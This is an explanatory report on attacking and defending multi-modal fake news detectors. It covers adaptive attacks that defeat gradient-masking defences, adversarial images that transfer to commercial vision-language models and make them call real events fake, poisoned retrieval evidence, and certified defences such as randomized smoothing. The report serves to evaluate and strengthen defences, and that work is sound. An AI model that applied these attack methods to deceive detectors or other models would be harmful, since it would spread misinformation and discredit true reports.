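Nobody knows yet whether the gains reported for multi-modal fake news detectors would survive an attacker who knows the defence. No published test on a defended detector of this kind clearly uses an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat the specific defence, so the gains have mostly been shown only against attackers who ignore it. Researchers have run many more adaptive attacks on image classifiers, and most of the defences they re-examined lost much or all of their reported benefit, though adversarial training held up best.

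### When the gradient fails but an attack would work

FGSM and PGD use the gradient to decide which way to move each pixel. If a defence makes the gradient zero, random or wrong, both attacks fail, even though a change that fools the detector may still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call such gradients obfuscated in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

Suppose a platform rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixels at 0.63 and 0.64 both become 0.6, so a tiny change doesn't affect the detector's error. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and FGSM returns the photograph unaltered. If rounding does no harm to clean posts, the recovery share is 100%. But an attacker who adds 0.1 to the pixel at 0.63 gets 0.73, which rounds to 0.7, so the full change reaches the detector even though FGSM could not find it.

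The attacker can get round this by keeping the rounding when computing the verdict and ignoring it when computing the gradient. If g is the rounding step and J the detector's error, the attacker uses

gradient of J(g(I)) with respect to I ≈ gradient of J at the point g(I).

This is reasonable because the rounded photograph is very close to the original. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works for many steps that have no useful gradient, including JPEG compression.

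Random defences cause a different problem. If the platform resizes each photograph by a random amount, a pixel change that helps at one size may do nothing at the next. The attacker can average the gradient over n random draws r of the defence:

average gradient = (1/n) · Σ ∇J(g_r(I)).

One defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation, and fixed a numerical error in the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% while changing each pixel by at most eight grey levels.

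A gradient can also shrink to nothing or grow out of control when a defence has many successive steps, as image purifiers do. BPDA can help here too, by approximating the gradient. An attack that succeeds this way shows that the defence is weak, but an attack may fail only because the approximation is poor. Later tests with more exact gradients showed that this had happened with diffusion purifiers.

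### The record in image classification

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks within the original papers' budgets defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The table gives results for four of them, one of them both with and without adversarial training.

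| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recode pixel values in discrete steps ("thermometer encoding") | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Crop, compress or rebuild the image (best version) | over 60% | 0% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Restore the image with a generative model (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |

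Random resizing is the closest of these defences to Chen and colleagues' resizing defence. Its designers considered an attack that covers many more of the possible sizes and positions, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Attackers were able to defeat random resizing by averaging over random draws.

The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of eight grey levels, and the other kept 15% against perturbations of about four. These figures are modest, but the new attacks did not contradict the designers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training gave 30% accuracy, worse than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the model for a stronger one.

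Almost no defence papers included an adaptive test in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. Their attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, and most of the defences were no better than an undefended model.

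The word "adaptive" in a paper is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Designers of the thirteen defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. The successful attacks needed no new tools and were simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't give a failure rate for defences in general.

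One of these attacks, which matters a good deal for fake news detectors, targets defences that try to recognise altered images instead of correcting them. The attacker picks a natural image of another class and changes the photograph until it produces the same values inside the network as the chosen image, so a defence that looks for unusual internal values finds none.

### What a sound test requires

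A sound test attacks the whole defended system. If a detector resizes a photograph, encodes it and fuses it with a caption, the attacker should be able to compute gradients from the final output back to the pixels of the uploaded file. The test should also let the attacker change the photograph and caption at the same time, since two changes that fail separately may succeed together.

If a defence is randomised, the attack should average over its randomness, and the test should submit each post several times, as a real attacker could.

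The tester should also keep adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many an attack needed. They argue that making each attack slower to compute does not in itself make a defence more robust. Wu and colleagues used ten steps in every test of MADSL.

Combining attacks post by post is also important. Suppose one attack fools a detector on posts 1 to 400 of a 1,000-post test, and another fools it on posts 401 to 800. If the detector is right about all the remaining posts in each case, its accuracy is 60% under either attack alone. An attacker who uses whichever attack works on each post reduces accuracy to 20%.

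Finally, an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because it can turn a fake post into a copy of a genuine post that the detector labels real. If accuracy on fake posts doesn't fall to zero, the attack is faulty and its results at smaller budgets are weak evidence of robustness. For a multi-modal detector, this check must let the attack change both the image and the text. Even a perfect attack may fail if it can change only the image, because the caption decides some verdicts.

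Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack:

- One gradient step does more damage than many.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient attack doesn't.
- A larger budget does no more damage.

The last of these appears in two tests of detectors. Chen and colleagues got accuracies of about 30% at all three image budgets, although the largest was ten times the smallest. The detectors may have classified the remaining posts correctly from their unaltered captions, or the attack may have stalled. If it stalled, the undefended detectors were weaker than they looked, and the recovery share for resizing was calculated from an accuracy that was too high. In King and colleagues' test on scam pages, the retrained detector caught slightly more pages at 32 grey levels than at 16, although a sound attack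 should be at least as effective with the larger budget.

### Tests on misinformation detectors

The table applies these principles to defences for misinformation detectors. "Not tested" means that nobody appears to have tried an adaptive attack on the defence in such a detector, so it isn't evidence that the defence fails.

| Defence | Detector | Attack in the test | What the attack changed | New to the defence? | Result of an adaptive attack |
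|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing (Chen and colleagues) | Five multi-modal detectors | Static | Image | Yes | Not tested; similar defences failed on image classifiers |
| Adversarial training on text (Chen and colleagues) | Five multi-modal detectors | Static | Text | Unclear | Not tested |
| Adversarial training in MADSL (Wu and colleagues) | Multi-modal | Unclear | Unclear (pixels or features) | No | Unclear |
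| Training on hostile comments (*CogniDir*) | Text and comments | Static | Comments | No | Not tested |
| Activation clustering (Chen and colleagues) | BDANN, multi-modal | Static | Training images | Yes | Not tested; failed on an image classifier |
| Filtering evidence with CLIP (Yan and colleagues) | Four multi-modal detectors | Static | Text and image evidence | Yes | Not tested |
| Splitting claims into parts (He and colleagues) | Text claims | Adaptive | Text evidence | Yes | Lost at least half its advantage |

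A "yes" in the fifth column is less impressive for resizing, activation clustering and evidence filtering, because they don't train on attacks and so every attack is new to them. Adversarial training and comment training do learn from attacks, so a new attack is a real test of them, but neither MADSL nor the main CogniDir experiments included one.

None of these tests attacked a defended detector by changing both the image and the text of a post. Chen and colleagues ran their combined attack only on undefended detectors. King and colleagues attacked a retrained detector through both inputs, but it detects scam pages and had been trained on the same levels of attack used in the test.

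Some of the missing adaptive attacks would be easy to run. Yan and colleagues' filter first uses CLIP to rank planted texts by how well they match the photograph. An attacker has the photograph and can download CLIP, so they could write fifty false reports, score them all and publish the highest-scoring one. In the example that pairs a photograph of Tim Henman with a caption about Nick Clegg, a false report that put both men at the same event would probably rank much higher than one about Clegg alone.

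MADSL has a different weak point: its image encoder, VGG-19, stays fixed during training. An attacker could alter a fake post's photograph until VGG-19 produced the same output as it does for a photograph from a genuine post. Adversarial training of the later layers couldn't counter a perfect match, because those layers would receive the same input for both photographs. The effect would be the same as when Chen and colleagues swapped real images into fake posts, an attack that nearly always succeeded, except that readers would still see the original picture. Real matches are imperfect and the swap was tested on an older detector, so the attack's success on MADSL can't be predicted from this, but it should be tested.

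The closest adaptive tests are on models other than multi-modal fake news detectors. The adversarially trained encoders in *CivicBench* kept part of their advantage under these attacks, which is consistent with earlier results in image classification.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) gives an encouraging result for poisoned data. It tests CASCADE, a method that searches for poisoned image-caption pairs in the training data of models like CLIP. In the adaptive attack, the trigger does more than mark a picture. The attacker optimises it so that the encoder places the marked picture near captions of the class they want, which makes the false pairing look consistent. Three such attacks lowered CASCADE's AUROC by only 0.029, 0.039 and 0.048. (AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one.)

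The paper suggests that CASCADE held up because it compares images and captions using a separate generative model, which the attack did not target. If so, optimising the trigger against that model as well would be a stricter test.

### What real attackers know

All these adaptive tests assume an attacker who knows a lot about the system, but people who post false news rarely do. They probably don't know the detector's weights or whether the platform purifies images. They may not even need to attack the detector, since they can put a new caption on a genuine old photograph without any computation. A defence that stops ready-made attacks can therefore be useful even if an expert could defeat it.

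Suppose 1,000 people each try to get an altered photograph past a detector. 990 of them use a tool that wasn't designed to get around the defence, and the other ten use one that was. If the defence stops 90% of the first group and none of the second, it stops 891 of the 1,000 attacks. That lasts only until one of the ten shares an adaptive tool with the rest. The share of attackers who can adapt therefore depends more on how easily methods spread than on how many attackers are experts.

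Athalye and colleagues accept that designers may keep some things secret, such as a model's weights, but argue that a convincing test should still assume the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can submit queries. The assumption about queries fits social media well, because someone who posts a picture can often see whether it gets a warning label.

Developing an adaptive attack used to require an expert. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the defence. AI agents have since begun to do this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had agents attack published defences on their own. The best combination of agents broke 87% of simplified, exercise-like defences and 37% of real ones. Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so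 the share is probably higher now. A defence that relies on the cost of expert labour will probably give less protection over time.

### Public encoders and transferred attacks

An attacker also needs less access than the term "white-box" suggests. Sharma and Patil built all 675 of their detectors from public encoders with frozen weights and trained only a small classifier on top. Logistic regression, the simplest of the three classifiers they tried, matched the more complex XGBoost on their main score (76.42 against 76.34). The only secret part of a detector like this may be a weighted sum, and an attacker could train a similar one on public data.

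Attackers may not need even that, because an image altered to mislead a public encoder can also mislead any system that uses that encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives the example of a model that mistakes a tank for an ambulance.

Attacks can also transfer to models whose encoders the attacker has never seen. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested this on commercial models. They altered a photograph x₀ by solving

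maximise Σ cos(f(x), f(target)), with no pixel of x more than ε from x₀,

where the sum runs over several public CLIP encoders f. The target can be another picture or a piece of text. They used ordinary PGD with 15,000 steps and usually a budget of eight grey levels.

One experiment used eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Moon landing and the state funeral of Shinzo Abe, each altered to match the text "fake news". Six models were asked five times whether each photograph was authentic. The table shows how often the models called the event fake.

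| Model | Answers, out of 40, that called a real event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 |

These counts are only a rough guide because they come from eight photographs, but the attackers had no access to the weights of the commercial models. Zhang and colleagues also applied random changes to the picture during optimisation so that the perturbation would transfer better, which meant the attack didn't depend on one exact version of the image. Optimising this way is similar to averaging over a random defence, so simple resizing might not stop the attack, although they didn't test that.

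The attack seems better at discrediting true posts than at supporting false ones. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures to make each person pass for one of the other nine. Four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%. Any misidentification can make a true caption look wrong, but a false caption looks right only if the model identifies the particular person named in it.

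Web evidence gives some protection. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of a headline announcing a billionaire's death to resemble Elon Musk, then asked Grok about it. Grok rejected the claim that Musk had died because nothing else confirmed it, and no change to the picture could have supplied that confirmation. But the same kind of alteration can also make a search return the wrong results. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. If an attacker did this to the crocodile photograph, a detector might never find the old page about a river jetty that proves the caption false.

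Transferred attacks have other limits. They work badly on pictures with a lot of readable text, and Zhang and colleagues had to raise the perturbation budget to 32 grey levels for photographs of medicine boxes. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed against every model, because the models could still read the article. The changes can also leave visible traces, and a model that explains its answer in detail may mention something that isn't in the picture.

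These limits make an attack less reliable, but an attacker can keep trying. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a defence that stops 95% of attempts can still fail against someone who tests many variants privately before posting one. If each variant has an independent 5% chance of working, 45 variants give a 90% chance that at least one works. A platform can limit how many posts an account may test, but it can't stop the attacker from testing variants on another model with a similar encoder.

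## Can a defence come with a mathematical guarantee?

Yes, but the guarantees proved so far cover only small changes, and nobody appears to have published one for a detector that judges fake news from text and images together. Such a guarantee, called a certificate, proves that no change to one particular input within a stated limit can alter the detector's verdict. It covers every attack within that limit, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who knows the detector and its defence completely. An uncertified defence may have passed its tests only because the attacks used in them were weak.

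### Randomized smoothing

Most of the certificates below use randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius it can guarantee for images with Gaussian noise. The method works with any classifier, because the proof uses only the classifier's answers:

1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each copy.
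2. Classify all the copies and take the majority label as the verdict.
3. From the votes, compute p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority label.
4. Compute the certified radius, which for two labels is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The verdict can't change if the attack's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values) is less than R.

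This works because the noise is much larger than the attack. Adding noise to the original and to a slightly altered version produces nearly the same collection of pictures, so the two votes can't differ much. At worst, a change of length L lowers the probability of the majority label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ), which stays above one half as long as L is less than R.

Suppose σ is 0.25, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the detector labels 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies of the crocodile photograph "fake". We can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9, which gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

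This radius covers a change of 82 grey levels to a single pixel value, or about 0.2 grey levels to each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. A change of 4/255 to every value has length 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1, which is 19 times the radius. Even a change of 0.01 to every value, the smallest budget in Chen and colleagues' attacks on the five older detectors, has length 3.9. This certificate therefore doesn't cover the attacks that did most of the damage to those detectors.

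More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the radius would be at most 3.8σ. A radius of 6.1 would therefore require a σ of about 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The table shows how certified accuracy on ImageNet falls as the radius grows. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with at least the given radius. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

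| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Classifying a picture without certifying a radius needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. But with so few, the vote was too close to give a verdict on 12% of images. An attacker can also cause this with a change slightly smaller than the radius, so a platform would need a rule for posts that get no verdict.

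Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extended the theory to models that answer in text. They calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough, with minimal loss. But using fewer copies shrinks the largest possible radius. With 100 copies, the formula above gives at most 1.5σ at the same confidence, even if every copy gets the same label.

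### Certificates for text

Certificates for text usually guarantee that a prediction will hold if no more than a certain number of words are changed. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and substituted words. The method makes copies of the text, deletes most of the words in each at random instead of adding noise, and takes a vote among the predictions for the copies.

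This defence was tested on two datasets of unreliable news, which makes it the closest thing to a certified fake news detector, though it reads only text. On LUN, where articles average 270 words, the median certificate covered six edits, and accuracy on unaltered articles fell from 99.2% to 98.3%. On SatNews, where articles average 385 words, the median certificate covered eight edits, and accuracy fell from 94.2% to 92.1%.

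Captions are much shorter. If the method deleted each word with 90% probability, as it did on LUN, 48% of the copies of "Crocodile in the flooded metro this morning" would contain no words. On news items averaging 38 words, the median certificate covered two edits.

Like any limit on changed words, counting edits also doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. A certificate for one inserted word requires the detector to give the true "No crocodile" caption the same label as the false original. The paraphrase beginning "Croc spotted" is eight edits away, so a certificate for six edits doesn't cover it.

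### Two separate certificates do not add up

Certifying the photograph and the caption separately does not, in general, guarantee that the post is safe when both change, as Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*.

The image radius of 0.32 applies only if the caption stays the same. Suppose an attacker changes one word, and the share of noisy photographs labelled "fake" falls from 90% to 55%. The verdict is still "fake", so a certificate for one changed word holds. But with p at 0.55, the image radius is only 0.25 × 0.126, or about 0.03. An image change of length 0.1, well inside the original radius, might now reverse the verdict. A certificate for a multi-modal detector therefore has to cover changes to the image and caption together.

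### MMCert

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first certified defence for multi-modal models. Its guarantee covers attacks that alter a limited number of elements in each modality, such as pixels or video frames, by any amount. The defence draws many random samples of the input, each with a fixed number of elements from each modality, and takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on them.

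An attack can affect only samples that contain an altered element. The chance that a sample contains none is

q = Π [C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) ÷ C(nᵢ, kᵢ)],

where modality i has nᵢ elements, the attacker alters rᵢ of them, each sample keeps kᵢ, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. At worst, the attack moves all the other samples from the leading label to the runner-up. Apart from a small rounding term, the verdict is therefore safe if the leading label's probability is ahead by at least 2(1 − q).

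One test was recognising emotions in recordings with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Each sample kept 5 of the video frames and 1,000 of the audio frames. If the attacker alters eight frames of each type, q is 61% and the required lead is 78 percentage points. MMCert certified correct verdicts for more than 40% of the recordings. Wang and colleagues also adapted an older method by pooling both modalities into one list before sampling, and it certified none. Pooling takes the same fraction of both modalities on average, which lowers q to 54% here.

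With ten altered elements in each modality, MMCert certified nothing either. Certification then requires a lead of 92.7 points, but even if all 100 samples agree, they establish a probability of only about 91.5% at the confidence level used. The limit therefore came partly from the small number of samples, and drawing more would extend the guarantee but require more computation.

Eight video frames last about a quarter of a second, and eight audio frames less than half a millisecond. MMCert also beat the pooled method in the other test, which was finding the road in pairs of colour and depth images. Neither test combined images with text. FGSM can alter every pixel in a photograph, so a certificate that counts altered pixels gives no protection against it.

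### Certifying an image and its text together

Delattre and colleagues' own method comes closer to what a fake news detector needs. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens in the text, then computes a single worst case over changes to both. They tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that filters unsafe content, using memes whose image and text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. Fake news detectors face a similar problem when a genuine photograph has a false caption.

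On average, the certificate covered an image change of length 3.76 combined with one token added to the end of the text. A certificate for the image alone reached 3.99. These averages come from 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, so they leave out the hardest cases. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the certificate covered an average of 0.33 tokens, so at least two thirds of the memes had no certified protection against even one changed token.

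The image radii look large partly because the filter flags a meme if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about one in 22,000) look unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, as in the crocodile example, this threshold alone would raise the image radius from 0.32 to 1.30. A fake news detector with such a rule could flag many genuine posts. The certificate also works in only one direction, so it wouldn't stop an attacker from getting a true report flagged.

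Noise across the whole text lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.8% in one setting. When the noise was limited to the added tokens, accuracy was 94.0%, but the certificate then covers only additions at the end. Certification took about 500 seconds per meme on a modern graphics processor, or 44 seconds in a faster version with smaller certificates.

Delattre and colleagues also tried sampling in the style of MMCert on 100 memes and certified none. This comparison looks unfair, because the memes were still flagged in an average of 12% of samples when half of each input remained, far above 0.0046%. They must have held the sampling method to a stricter threshold, probably a majority vote. The drop to 12% still points to a problem with sampling. If a verdict depends on one word and one patch of the picture, and each sample keeps half of the text and half of the picture, only a quarter of the samples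 contain both.

*Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) derives a lower bound on the size of the input change needed to alter the verdict, without repeated votes. It calculates the bound from the correct label's lead in each modality and a limit on how fast the scores can change. If the lead is 2 and a change of length 1 can reduce it by at most 4, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the verdict.

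### Certifying only the encoder

Certifying a whole detector is hard. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that certificates are best suited to single components, such as an image encoder, and that certifying fusion end to end remains difficult.

In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify the encoders that many newer detectors use. They average an encoder's output over many noisy copies of an image and prove how similar this average must stay to the original output when the image is changed. With noise of σ = 0.5 and two small added networks that reduce its effect, the certified cosine similarity stayed at 0.5 or more for changes up to an average length of 0.46 for CLIP and 0.51 for SigLIP 2. Without the added networks, these average lengths were 0.10 and 0.13.

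A similarity of 0.5 between the outputs for the original and altered images may not protect the verdict. Suppose a detector uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits a photograph, and their similarity is 0.3 before the attack. By Xia and colleagues' formula, the altered image's similarity to the caption could then be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.98, so the fit could score as terrible or nearly perfect. A useful guarantee for this detector would need a much tighter limit, which would make the radius smaller.

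### Certificates for web evidence

None of these certificates covers false pages that an attacker plants for a detector to find. A certificate against that attack has to assume a limit on the number of planted passages instead. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, split the search results into separate groups, have a language model answer from each group, and combine the answers so that a few bad groups have limited influence. For some questions, they can prove a minimum answer quality that holds whatever the planted passages contain, as long as their number stays within the limit. They tested the method on question answering and long text generation, not on fake news detection.

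*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of model runs by combining the evidence before the language model reads it. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. The guarantee is weaker than that result, because it limits how far poisoned passages can shift the numbers that represent the combined evidence but does not ensure that the final answer stays the same.

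The guarantee also requires more than half of all possible groups of passages to contain no planted ones. With ten passages in groups of two, 28 of the 45 possible pairs meet this condition if two passages are planted, but only 21, fewer than half, if three are. In Yan and colleagues' tests of multi-modal detectors on NewsCLIPpings, planted texts slightly outnumbered genuine ones, so the guarantee would not have applied.

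### A certified verdict can still be wrong

A certificate guarantees that a detector's verdict will stay the same if the input changes within a set limit, but it does not guarantee that the verdict is correct. If a detector wrongly labels a post "real" when it pairs the metro caption with an unaltered photograph of the river jetty, smoothing may well certify that label with a large radius.

An attacker can also produce this result deliberately. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that makes smooth changes larger than the certified radius but often harder to see than ordinary perturbations. The altered image gets the wrong label and a valid certificate for that label. The certificate is still mathematically correct because it covers small changes to the image the classifier received, which here is the altered one. A platform therefore can't treat a large radius as evidence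 that a post is genuine or that nobody has tampered with it.

Certificates can help an attacker, because the certified radius shows which changes are too small to work. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used this information to attack certified models, and the median change needed to fool them was more than 10% smaller than in similar attacks.
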